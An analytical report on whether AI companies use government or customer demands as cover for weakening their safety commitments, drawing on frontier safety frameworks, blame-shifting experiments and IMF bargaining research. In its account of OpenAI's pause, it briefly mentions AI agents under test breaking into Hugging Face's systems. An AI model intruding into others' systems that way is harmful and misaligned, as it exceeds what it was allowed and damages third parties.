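# Outside demands as cover for weakening AI companies' safety commitments

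## What AI companies have promised and what outsiders demand of them

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published promises about how they will test their models, what they will let customers do with them, and when they will hold a model back. In this report, a safety commitment is an AI company's public statement that it will do, or not do, something for the sake of safety. Most are voluntary, and companies revise them often. Governments, customers and competitors also press for revisions, so a company that weakens a commitment can often point to an outsider who wanted it weaker.

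Suppose an AI company promises to show its safety test results to outside reviewers, then stops a year later and says the government left it no choice. That may be true, or the company may have found the reviewers a nuisance and used a letter from an official as an excuse to drop them. The public sees the same thing in both cases, so it would need other evidence to tell which explanation is true.

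AI companies have been retreating from their safety commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so their verdict is not neutral. But the companies' written policies did change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, opened with a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the company's 2026 rewrite no longer made that promise unilaterally.

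### Four kinds of commitment

The most detailed commitments are in safety frameworks, the policies companies publish on the most severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers twelve frameworks, the earliest from September 2023. Most are based on if-then commitments: if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous capability (a threshold), the company will apply stated safeguards, or stop until it has them. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

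OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each area of risk. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may not deploy such a model without sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

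OpenAI has since had to apply the Critical rule. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on August 7 that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and left many other Astra workloads paused until they met new security requirements, while smaller-scale training continued. It had also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in a separate incident. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model met the threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

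OpenAI slowed development and stopped parts of it, but did not halt it completely. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether a model that "may" be Critical already triggers the rule, and on when OpenAI specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI decided both points itself. A company can therefore relax an if-then commitment without changing its text, through how it judges whether the condition has been met or whether it has done what the commitment requires.

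A company can also change the text of its framework. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the shareholders. All twelve frameworks in the METR survey include terms for revising them, so a company that follows those terms breaks no rule by changing its framework.

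Usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with a model, are a second kind of commitment. OpenAI prohibits the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and it cited that ban in 2025 when it decided to handle the risk of AI persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. The framework's amendment procedure covers only the framework, so it does not require OpenAI to bring changes to usage policy rules, such as this ban, before the Safety Advisory Group.

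A company can also write a restriction into a contract with a particular customer. In the best-known current case, Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while the Pentagon demanded any lawful use. Neither party can change a signed contract alone, so this kind of commitment is firmer than a policy on a website, but it is harder to inspect because companies rarely publish their contracts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for reviewing major contracts for consistency with the company's safety framework. A company with such a check has little excuse for discovering a conflict between a contract and a commitment only after signing.

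AI companies have also made joint pledges to governments. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. No signatory can change the shared text alone, but each writes its own framework and can weaken it while still honouring the pledge to have one.

The law has begun to cover some of these promises. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that world leaders commissioned at a 2023 summit, found that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary but that a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into legal requirements. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A developer still chooses most of what goes into its framework, but ignoring it can now break the law.

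### How much force a demand has

An outside demand is any request or requirement from outside the company that it change its conduct. Companies also cite pressures that are not demands in the ordinary sense, such as a competitor's actions or legislators' failure to act. The table ranks all these demands and pressures by legal force, from strongest to weakest. Compulsion means the demand leaves the company no lawful way to keep its commitment.

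| Source of pressure | What happens if the company keeps its commitment | Can it amount to compulsion? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute or court order | The company breaks the law | Yes, if no lawful alternative remains |
| Condition of a contract | It loses the business, or is in breach if it has already signed | Normally not, since it could have declined to sign |
| Threat of a penalty | It risks the penalty, which it may be able to contest | Not unless a binding order follows |
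| Informal request | It disappoints whoever asked | No |
| A rival's conduct | It may lose customers or its technical lead | No |
| Absence of regulation | Nothing follows directly | No |

A demand can be expensive to refuse without being legally binding. An official's threat to shut a company out of a large market may frighten its directors far more than a statute with a small fine, but they can lawfully refuse the official's demand, while the statute may leave them no lawful choice. The table ranks contract conditions above threats because a court will enforce a contract once the company has signed it, whereas an official who makes a threat may lack the authority to carry it out. A company that gives way to a ruinous threat may well deserve sympathy, but the accurate explanation is that refusing would have cost too much, not that it had no choice. Others can then ask how much refusing would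 have cost.

Even a statute may leave a company ways to keep its safety commitment. Legislators often allow several ways to comply, and the company may be able to apply for an exemption, appeal against an order or withdraw a product from the jurisdiction. Some laws also require companies to keep their commitments. Senate Bill 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the company can hardly blame the bill for the loss of a safeguard.

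OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable protection, even if nobody has asked OpenAI to lower them. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If OpenAI uses this clause, a competitor's conduct will be part of the reason, but OpenAI will be making the decision under a rule it wrote. Anthropic also ties some promises to what rivals do, but those promises call for more caution. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will delay its own development as needed to match them.

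The absence of regulation is the weakest of these reasons, because it doesn't prevent a company from holding back. It can put a company that holds back at a disadvantage, since competitors remain free to go ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A company that isn't legally required to hold a model back can still choose to do so. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on the day the essay appeared, so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

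### Telling cover from compulsion

A company uses an outside demand as cover if it tells the public that the demand forced it to make a change it would have made, to the same extent, without the demand. In practice, this means presenting a weakening as forced when the demand did not require it, or did not require all of it. The extent matters a great deal because real demands usually require some change, and the dispute is over how much.

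Anthropic has promised that when it sends its reports on model risk for external review, it will remove only what it must to comply with legal prohibitions or to preserve its legal rights. It expressly rules out removing material merely because it is sensitive. A promise like this can help distinguish the four cases below, which look alike at first. The first three are invented, and the last is real.

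- Compulsion: export-control law forbids a company to show reviewers one chapter of a report, and the company removes that chapter.
- Over-compliance, or giving up more than a demand requires: the company's lawyers are unsure how far the law reaches, so it removes three chapters and says that it is being careful.
- Cover: the company removes three chapters and says that the law required it to remove all three.
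- An openly owned change of mind: in July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, giving the sensitivity of some information and its own growth as reasons.

Over-compliance and cover can involve the same conduct, but they differ in what the company tells people about it. In both invented versions, the law requires the company to leave out one chapter and the company chooses to leave out the other two, so the decision is only partly forced. The same split can arise with a weaker demand. If one large customer insists that a company lift a restriction, and the company lifts it for every customer, that customer's pressure explains at most why the company lifted it for that customer.

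A change that a company openly takes responsibility for may still be a bad one, but it does not necessarily weaken the company's safety commitments. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 to revise its Preparedness Framework, it cited Astra's capabilities and the Hugging Face incident, not an outside order. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the company's view that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. Critics can challenge that reasoning without first working out whether someone else made the decision.

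A company that says "we had to" is claiming both that an outside demand caused the change and that the change was necessary, and either can be true without the other. A company may drop a safeguard because an official politely asked it to, when it would otherwise have kept it. The request then caused the change but did not make it necessary. Conversely, a legislature may prohibit a safeguard that the company was already planning to abandon. The company would have made the change anyway, but it can now accurately say that the law requires it. This second case counts as compulsion even if the company welcomed the law, provided that the change goes no further than the law requires. That becomes doubtful if the company lobbied for the prohibition.

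Outsiders can seldom check whether a company would have weakened a safety commitment without outside demands. Companies make these decisions in private, and the people involved may support the same decision for different reasons. Those who later explain it publicly want to keep the trust of employees and customers, and a company that welcomed the demands can give the same explanation as one that gave in reluctantly. Internal documents might settle the question, but they tend to become public only through lawsuits or leaks.

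What the demand required and what the company changed are easier to establish. Comparing the demand with the old and new versions of the commitment shows the excess, the part of the change that the demand cannot explain. A redline, which marks every change between two versions of a text, makes it quick to see what the company changed. As of May 2026, Anthropic's (2026) online version history listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but none for version 3.0, the comprehensive rewrite, where readers would have the most to compare.

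The comparison has limits. Some demands are secret, or too vague for anyone to say what would have satisfied them. A company may go further than a demand requires out of honest legal caution as well as opportunism. A company that wants to go further may also limit itself to exactly what was demanded, which leaves no excess to find. Dates sometimes help, because a draft of the change that is older than the demand is strong evidence that the company wanted the change anyway.

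## Why blaming an outsider reduces blame

Presenting a change as forced helps a company only if people then blame it less. Blame shifting means attributing an unpopular decision to someone else in order to be held less responsible for it. Political scientists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in governments, and economists have since measured it in laboratory experiments. Most of the evidence suggests that it works, though some suggests that leaders do better by accepting the blame.

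### Avoiding blame before seeking credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He traced this to a negativity bias among voters, who are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Suppose a government cuts a benefit for a million people and spends the money on a different million. It may still lose votes overall, because the people who lost the benefit are more likely to remember at the next election. Even a politician with high ambitions has to avoid blame first, because losing office over the cut would end the chance to achieve anything else.

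Weakening a safety commitment can divide people in a similar way. Employees who joined because of the commitment and customers who relied on it lose something they were told they could count on. The users who gain, perhaps by getting a new model a few weeks earlier, may never learn why. A company has no voters, but its staff can resign, its customers can leave and legislators can regulate it.

Weaver described several strategies that politicians adopt for this reason:

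- Agenda limitation: they keep the unpopular question from coming up.
- Passing the buck: they make someone else take the decision.
- Scapegoating: they blame someone else for the decision or its results.
- Jumping on the bandwagon: they desert an unpopular position and join the popular side.
- Circling the wagons: they spread responsibility over so many people that nobody bears much of it.

A politician passes the buck by letting someone else make a decision, as when a minister lets an independent commission set fuel prices. A minister who sets the prices and then blames foreign oil producers is scapegoating, because the choice was still the minister's. Likewise, an AI company passes the buck if it lets a government agency decide whether to release a model, but it scapegoats the agency if it makes the decision itself and then says the agency made it. Cover is scapegoating of this kind, even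 when the agency did ask for something.

Weaver also found that politicians give up discretion to avoid blame, even where keeping it would have let them claim credit. For example, legislators who tie a pension to inflation lose the credit for raising it but avoid having to defend the size of each increase.

The political scientist Christopher Hood later sorted blame-avoidance strategies into three groups, and companies can use all of them. One group, presentation strategies, affects what people hear about a decision. For example, an AI company might stop outside reviews of its models and announce this under the heading "compliance update".

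Agency strategies change who makes a decision, or who appears to make it. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) gives the example of firms that supply a temporary chief restructuring officer to a company in financial distress. One such firm, the McShane Group, advertised that this executive could make the unpopular decisions and move on, so permanent leaders would arrive "untainted by any residual negative feelings". Bartling and Fischbacher added that companies may hire management consultants partly for the same reason, although consultants only give advice.

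Policy strategies reduce blame through the rules themselves, which people can write so that nobody seems to be deciding. For example, an AI company could promise in its safety framework to match whatever security standard a government agency sets. If the agency later relaxed the standard, the company's requirements would fall without anyone at the company having to announce a decision to lower them.

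Researchers also distinguish blame avoidance by its timing. Anticipatory blame avoidance happens before the public has noticed a matter, when people try to keep it hidden or arrange for someone else to be responsible if it comes out. For example, a company might ask a ministry whether a safeguard might conflict with new rules, hoping for a reply it can quote later. Reactive blame avoidance happens after criticism has started, as when a company drops the safeguard without comment and mentions the rules only when a newspaper asks.

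Outsiders have a better chance of catching reactive blame-shifting, because they can compare the company's first explanation with its later one. A company that prepared in advance can produce a genuine letter from the ministry, which will look like evidence that it was compelled unless the company's own request also comes to light. But a company that has arranged for the government to look like the decision-maker can hardly claim credit if the decision turns out well.

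### Experiments on handing over an unfair choice

Weaver's account explains why people try to shift blame, but not whether their audience accepts this. Bartling and Fischbacher tested this with students in Zurich. In the main version, groups of four divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One player, here called the decider, could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair one. The unfair split gave 9 points each to the decider and a second player, the deputy, and 1 each to the two recipients. The decider could instead hand the choice to the deputy, who then had to make it.

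One recipient, drawn at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players. Bartling and Fischbacher used the points taken from each player to measure how responsible the recipients held that player. They asked all the recipients in advance what they would do in every possible situation, so they could compare the same person's reactions to a direct choice and a delegated one.

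Recipients took an average of 4.27 points from deciders who chose the unfair split themselves. When the decider delegated and the deputy chose the unfair split, recipients took only 1.31 points from the decider and 3.96 from the deputy. Deciders who delegated could have guaranteed a fair split by choosing it themselves, but they avoided more than two thirds of the punishment.

Many deciders seem to have expected this. Only 17% delegated when recipients could not punish, but 56% did when recipients could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with expected earnings after punishment of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

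Bartling and Fischbacher also let deciders delegate the choice to a computerised die with a known 40% chance of producing the unfair split. They also ran the original game for ten rounds in changing groups.

| Version of the experiment | Points taken from a decider who chose the unfair split | Points taken from a decider who delegated, when the split was unfair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to a deputy | 4.27 | 1.31 | 69% |
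| Delegation to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | 36% |
| Delegation to a deputy, ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 75% |

Deciders could shift about twice as much blame to a person as to chance. Recipients didn't become harder to fool with experience, as their pattern of punishment stayed stable over the ten rounds. The share of deciders who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

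Two other experiments make it less likely that these results simply reflect the blame a deputy deserves for freely picking the unfair split. In Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), a player could either share $10 with a poorer player or take some or all of that amount from an intermediary. The intermediary then divided the $10 with the poorer player but had to keep at least as much as the first player had taken, so if the first player took the whole $10, nothing was left to share. A fourth player watched every move and could punish only the first player.

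The observers punished a player who took all $10 through the intermediary less than one who kept the $10 directly, although the poorer player got nothing either way. Punishment fell even when the intermediary was completely passive. According to Coffman's appendix, participants played four rounds and took all four roles, so many of the punishers had already played the role they were judging. In a separate study, he found that intermediaries also reduce the reward people receive for giving to charity, which fits the idea that they reduce credit as well as blame.

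In Oexl and Grossman's *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (2013), the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. A decider who acted selfishly through this intermediary still received less punishment, and earned more, than one who acted directly. The intermediary received more punishment than when the decider made the choice, despite being unable to make the outcome fair. People in these experiments evidently blamed whoever made the final choice, and gave too little thought to who could have prevented the unfair outcome.

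### What carries over to a company that names a government

A company that says "the government made us do it" presents itself as having had no say, so the figures for the deputy are more relevant than those for the decider who delegated. In Bartling and Fischbacher's main experiment, recipients took 3.96 points from deputies who chose the unfair split. When the decider chose it, they took only 0.75 points from the deputy, who still received the same 9 points. A player who profited from an unfair result was therefore punished about four fifths less if everyone could see that someone else had made the choice. An AI company that benefits from a weaker commitment has good reason to want the public to believe that an outsider chose it.

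Oexl and Grossman's result is less encouraging for companies, because even a meaningless choice attracted blame. Suppose a new law forces a company to drop a safeguard but lets it choose between two ways of doing so. If the company describes that choice openly, people may blame it for the whole change. So even a company that was forced to act has a reason to understate how much choice it had, and doing so does not by itself show that it wanted the change.

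Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility that clearly shows the difference between a request and a legal order. It divides responsibility in proportion to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. In their data, this measure explained more of the variation in punishment than measures based on the outcome, on people's intentions or on both together.

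Suppose observers think there is a 20% chance that an AI company will drop a certain safeguard this year. An official asks it to, and the chance rises to 30%. The company then drops the safeguard, which takes the chance to 100%. The official accounts for 10 of the 80 percentage points and the company for 70, so the company bears seven eighths of the responsibility. If the legislature had banned the safeguard instead, the chance would have risen from 20% to 100% before the company did anything. The legislature would then bear all the responsibility, unless the company had lobbied for the ban and so caused part of the rise. A company that describes the official's request as if it were a ban is trying to avoid its seven eighths of the responsibility.

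The laboratory differs from public life in ways that both help and hurt a company. Every participant could see who had made the choice. The public usually has only the company's account, and a company can falsely claim that it had no choice. But the government can dispute that account, which a passive intermediary cannot do. Officials may publish the letter or say that they never asked for so much. They may also keep quiet, particularly if they like to appear tough on the company, since its account helps them do so.

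In the die experiment, participants excused deciders more when another person had made the choice than when chance had. If the public reacts similarly, a company should shift more blame by naming an official who could have acted differently than by pointing to impersonal conditions such as "the market". None of these studies tested that comparison with companies.

Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objected that experiments of this type measure blameworthy behaviour only indirectly, through unequal divisions of money. This is a serious limitation here because students who lose a few francs to a stranger may not think the stranger did anything very wrong, whereas a broken safety promise can anger people who have lost no money. The experiments are good evidence that people can shift blame, but their percentages are not estimates of how much blame an AI company could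 shift.

### When deflecting blame backfires

People may also notice and resent an attempt to shift blame. In an experiment reported in *Shifting Blame?*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson explained an unfair division to the people who lost by it. When there was room for shifting blame, these receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson had announced the division. Spokespersons were more likely to express emotional regret, while decision-makers more often argued that the division was necessary. The receivers seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame. They did not need proof, so a company that announces with great sorrow that it had no choice could be punished before anyone has checked whether that is true.

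The strongest contrary evidence concerns political leaders. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, ran survey experiments in the United States, using a nationally representative panel and samples from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents read about a real or invented crisis. Miller and Reeves randomly assigned them to a version in which an elected executive accepted the blame, a version in which the executive blamed others, or a control group. They then asked whether respondents approved of the executive, how likely they were to vote for the executive, and what they thought of the executive's leadership.

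Executives who accepted blame kept more support than those who deflected it. Deflecting blame either had no effect on support or reduced it. These results held when Miller and Reeves accounted for the severity of the crisis and party loyalty. Most of the advantage seems to have arisen because respondents thought executives who took responsibility were better leaders.

This finding doesn't directly contradict Weaver, who described what politicians do, whereas Miller and Reeves tested what works. Politicians could be misjudging the public. The finding is harder to reconcile with the laboratory results, but those participants were judging a single act by an anonymous player and had no reason to ask whether the player would make a good leader. Voters do have to ask that about politicians, and a politician who says "it wasn't up to me" gives them a reason to doubt their ability to lead.

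Companies face both kinds of judgement. Someone who reads one headline about a change of policy may accept that the government was responsible and think no more about it. A hospital that plans to build its records system on a company's models needs to know whether the company's promises will last. If the company says it gave way to pressure from an official, the hospital may believe the explanation and still look for another supplier. Employees who joined a company because they expected it to resist pressure may react the same way.

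Miller and Reeves studied crises, however, and a company that weakens a safety commitment usually does so on purpose. A governor who takes responsibility for a slow flood response is admitting a failure and can promise to do better, but a company that drops a safeguard normally intends to leave it dropped. The public may reward the company less for taking responsibility, so the experiments do not show that taking responsibility for weakening a commitment is always the better strategy.

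### A simple model of when cover pays

A small model can bring these findings together. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an AI company has decided to weaken a commitment and is choosing between taking responsibility and falsely saying that a government forced it to act. Four quantities matter:

- B is the blame the company receives if it owns the decision.
- s is the share of that blame it can shift to the government if people believe the excuse.
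- d is the chance of exposure, meaning that people find out the demand did not require the change.
- P is the extra penalty for having misled them, on top of the original blame.

If the excuse holds, the company avoids blame of sB. This happens with probability 1 − d, so the expected saving is (1 − d)sB. If the excuse fails, the company bears all the original blame and the penalty as well, which gives an expected extra cost of dP. Cover therefore pays when

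(1 − d)sB > dP, or equivalently when d < sB / (sB + P).

With B = 10, s = 0.6 and P = 8, the company shifts 6 units of blame if the excuse works and takes on 8 more if people find it out. The excuse lowers the company's expected blame if d is below 6/14, or about 0.43, so it would still do so if the company expected to be found out one time in three.

The experiments suggest how the share s might vary, although they can't supply real values for a company. A share of 0.36, as with the die, would lower the limit to about 0.31, and a share of 0.81, as with the deputy who had no say, would raise it to about 0.50. If deflecting has no effect on blame or increases it, as Miller and Reeves found, s is zero or negative and cover is never worthwhile. Their results also suggest that owning a decision may bring some credit. If that credit took 2 units off the blame for an openly owned change, the limit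 would fall from 0.43 to about 0.29.

Safeguards against using outside demands as cover can change any of the four quantities. In the table, only one quantity changes at a time.

| Kind of safeguard | What it changes | Cover pays if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.43 |
| A named executive must publicly sign the change as the company's own decision | s falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.27 |
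| A court or contract partner can penalise a false claim of compulsion | P rises from 8 to 16 | 0.27 |
| The company must publish the demand and a redline, or let an outside reviewer see both | d rises | 0.43, but d is more likely to exceed it |
| The company makes its commitment clearer and better known | B rises from 10 to 20 | 0.60 |

Halving the share of blame that a company can shift has the same effect on the limit as doubling the penalty. Regulators and boards can therefore do either, and having an executive sign for the change costs much less than a lawsuit. The signature will achieve little, though, if the executive can sign a statement that the government left no alternative, so it has to cover the part of the change that the demand did not require.

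The last row of the table shows a problem for people who want stronger commitments. A clear, famous promise makes a retreat more embarrassing, which makes an excuse more valuable. The problem arises only if the penalty for misleading people, P, stays the same. If P doubled along with B, the limit would return to 0.43. A company that makes a more prominent promise would therefore need to accept a larger penalty for lying about why it broke that promise.

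The excuse can also affect whether the company weakens its commitment at all, which we have so far assumed it will. Suppose the chance of exposure is 0.2. A company that blames a government faces 4 units of blame if it isn't exposed and 18 if it is, an average of 6.8, compared with 10 if it takes responsibility. A company that valued the change at 8 units would therefore weaken its commitment if it could blame a government, but keep it if it had to take responsibility. The government's demand would then have caused the weakening, even though it didn't make it necessary.

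The relevant d is the company's own estimate when it writes its announcement. Executives may expect the relevant documents to stay secret, or to come out in a lawsuit years later, when those executives have left and few people care. Late discovery also tends to bring a smaller penalty. To deter companies from using outside demands as cover, a safeguard has to make exposure seem likely while the people who chose the excuse are still at the company and can be held accountable.

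## How a bargaining party gains from having its hands tied

Companies often negotiate over an outside demand before they give way to it. A company can influence what a government ends up asking for by saying what it can accept, and can influence what its staff and customers accept by telling them what the government wants. National leaders are in the same position when they bargain with foreign governments and answer to people at home. Political scientists have found that these leaders can use each side as an excuse with the other.

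### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's own side decides whether to accept it. Putnam called this decision ratification, a term he applied both to a vote in the US Senate and to a trade union's decision whether to cooperate with an austerity programme that its government has negotiated. In this report, ratifiers are the people at home whose acceptance a negotiator needs.

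A negotiator's win-set is the set of all agreements that the ratifiers on their side would accept in a yes-or-no vote. A deal has to lie in both sides' win-sets, so a negotiator with a large win-set is more likely to get one. But the deal will probably be worse for them, because the other side can push further before those ratifiers would reject it.

Suppose a union and an employer are negotiating a pay rise. The employer's board will approve anything up to 6%, and a majority of union members will accept 2% or more, so the two sides could settle anywhere between 2% and 6%. The union then changes its rules so that a deal needs the support of two thirds of its members, and the smallest rise that can pass becomes 4%. Being unable to settle for 3% helps the union, because the employer must now offer at least 4% to get a deal. But if the union then requires unanimity, and one member won't accept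 less than 7%, no deal is possible.

Putnam credited the general principle to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a negotiator's power often rests on a "manifest inability to make concessions". The inability only helps if the other side can see it. American diplomats used the tactic in talks with Panama over the canal, when the Secretary of State warned several times that sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty. Schelling also warned that a negotiator who fixes a position too firmly may get no agreement.

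Because having its hands tied can help a party in bargaining, negotiators have a reason to exaggerate how little their own side will accept. They can often get away with it because they know their own side's politics better than the other side does. Leaders who face little opposition at home, such as dictators, are at a disadvantage because they cannot credibly say that parliament would never agree.

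### The Bonn summit of 1978

In the Panama talks, American negotiators used people at home as an excuse with foreigners. Western and Japanese leaders did the reverse at a 1978 summit in Bonn, Putnam's main example, where they used foreigners as an excuse at home. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output. President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised new efforts to reach 7% growth. The governments carried out virtually the whole package.

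Putnam found that officials in Schmidt's office and in Germany's Economics Ministry had privately argued for more stimulus early that year, partly with the 1980 elections in mind. They had little hope of overcoming the Finance Ministry, a coalition partner and the banks. Schmidt acted reluctant in public to the end, and many people believed that foreigners had forced the stimulus on Germany. Only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed" into a policy he favoured.

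Something similar happened in the other two countries. Japan's trade ministry and its allies used American pressure as an argument against the Ministry of Finance. One insider there attributed the result 70% to foreign pressure and 30% to internal politics, while a trade ministry official guessed half and half. American negotiators occasionally even invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports.

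The foreign pressure was real, though. Putnam concluded that without it, the three governments very probably would not have made these changes on the same scale and at the same time, though he admitted that such a claim is hard to establish. He also concluded that the pressure would have failed if nobody in those governments had wanted the changes. So an outside demand can help cause a decision that the leader is glad to make.

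The package also gave people at home something their own government could not have given them alone. For example, some Americans who opposed higher oil prices might accept them in return for export jobs, which depended on faster growth abroad. A leader who wins over ratifiers this way has offered them a better deal, whereas one who merely tells them that foreigners insist has changed only what they believe, and they may be worse off if the claim is untrue.

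### Do governments use the IMF as an excuse?

We cannot tell from one summit how common such behaviour is. There are more cases at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), because it lends to many governments in financial trouble on conditions such as spending cuts. Putnam thought it misleading to say that the Fund "imposed" many of these programmes, since some leaders wanted the cuts anyway.

*Institutional Determinants of IMF Agreements* (Vreeland, 2004) explains how a president could use an IMF agreement to win legislators' votes for reform. The president can usually sign the agreement without the legislature's approval. Legislators lose little by rejecting a reform plan before the president signs, but rejecting it afterwards may cost the country its loan and frighten investors, so some who dislike the plan will vote for it.

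Uruguay's president, Luis Alberto Lacalle, signed an agreement with the IMF in 1990, although the country had strong reserves and did not need the loan. Many legislators from his own party denounced him, but the legislature reluctantly passed measures that the IMF demanded. In Nigeria in 1983, the president said the IMF would not dictate to his country, but his officials privately admitted that "the whole idea of bringing in the IMF is to get the alibis". They never got those alibis, because the IMF asked for more than the president could deliver.

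Vreeland then tested the idea on 179 countries between 1975 and 1996. He counted each country's veto players, the actors who can block a change of policy, such as a chamber of the legislature or a party in a coalition. If leaders use the Fund to get past opponents, leaders who face more veto players should want its programmes more. The Fund should be less willing to give them programmes, because they can promise less reform.

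The raw figures fit this reasoning. Countries with one or two veto players were in IMF programmes 30–35% of the time, those with three or four 40–45%, and those with five or more less than 5%. Vreeland also used a statistical model to estimate the government's decision and the Fund's separately. In one version, going from one veto player to two raised the probability that the government wanted a programme from 0.30 to 0.52, and lowered the probability that the Fund did from 0.38 to 0.23.

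These estimates are fragile. Researchers can see which agreements the two sides signed, but when there was no agreement they rarely know which side refused, so they have to infer it using the model. Only 437 observations had all the necessary data. The number of veto players also doesn't measure what those players wanted. Vreeland acknowledged that a president who opposes reform may face a legislature full of reformers.

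Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, looked for the same pattern in later data and did not find it. Governments with more coalition partners were no keener on IMF programmes. Stone also sorted the conditions attached to programmes in 96 countries between 1992 and 2002 into 19 categories. Each extra party in a coalition narrowed the range of conditions by about 2%, and presidential systems received 7% fewer conditions than parliamentary ones. If leaders were using the Fund to overcome opponents, those with the most opposition should have accepted the widest range.

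Leaders with strong opposition at home thus seem mostly to have used it to concede less, as Schelling described. Stone accepted that some leaders had also used the Fund against their opponents, and Russia's president Boris Yeltsin did both.

Stone's evidence is better at showing the general pattern than at ruling out particular cases, because he counted the kinds of conditions without identifying which ones a government secretly wanted. A president who wanted one harsh condition and negotiated the removal of three others would look like someone resisting the Fund.

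### What leaders say about the Fund

One might also expect leaders who wanted an excuse to blame the IMF in public. For *Perfect Scapegoats?* (2024), Heinkelmann-Wild, Hunter and Shim collected 3,349 speeches by heads of government in Argentina, Ecuador, Greece, Ireland, South Korea, Sri Lanka and Ukraine. The speeches covered nine large IMF programmes between 1997 and 2023 and contained 824 statements about the IMF. The researchers coded each statement by hand as blaming the IMF, defending it or neutral.

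Neutral statements were the most common, and leaders defended the Fund more often than they blamed it. They defended it more when their country had a large foreign debt or had received a large loan, presumably because they needed the Fund's support. Left-wing governments blamed it more, as their supporters tend to dislike its policies. Leaders also defended it less as a programme went on and the cuts began to hurt. In Argentina, President Néstor Kirchner blamed the Fund in 43% of his statements about it in 2003 and in 74% in 2005.

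Governments that had signed the agreement themselves also blamed the Fund less often, in 8% of their statements compared with 26% for governments that had not. Leaders who criticise a deal they signed invite the question of why they signed it.

Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues drew from Putnam's theory the prediction that governments would attack the Fund most before a programme starts, so that their voters look hard to satisfy and the Fund softens its terms. They found little support for it. Only 5% of statements before the start blamed the Fund, compared with 12.8% over the whole programme. The test may have missed some of this behaviour, because leaders can point to opposition at home in private, as Carter did when he warned Panama's leader about the Senate in a personal letter.

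The programmes in the sample are unusually large and controversial, so leaders may talk differently about ordinary ones. The coding also makes it hard to tell who took responsibility. It counts leaders who said the Fund had left them no choice as blaming the Fund, but counts those who said there was no better alternative as defending the programme. Both groups were playing down their own part in the decision, so the figures for blame may understate how often leaders made excuses.

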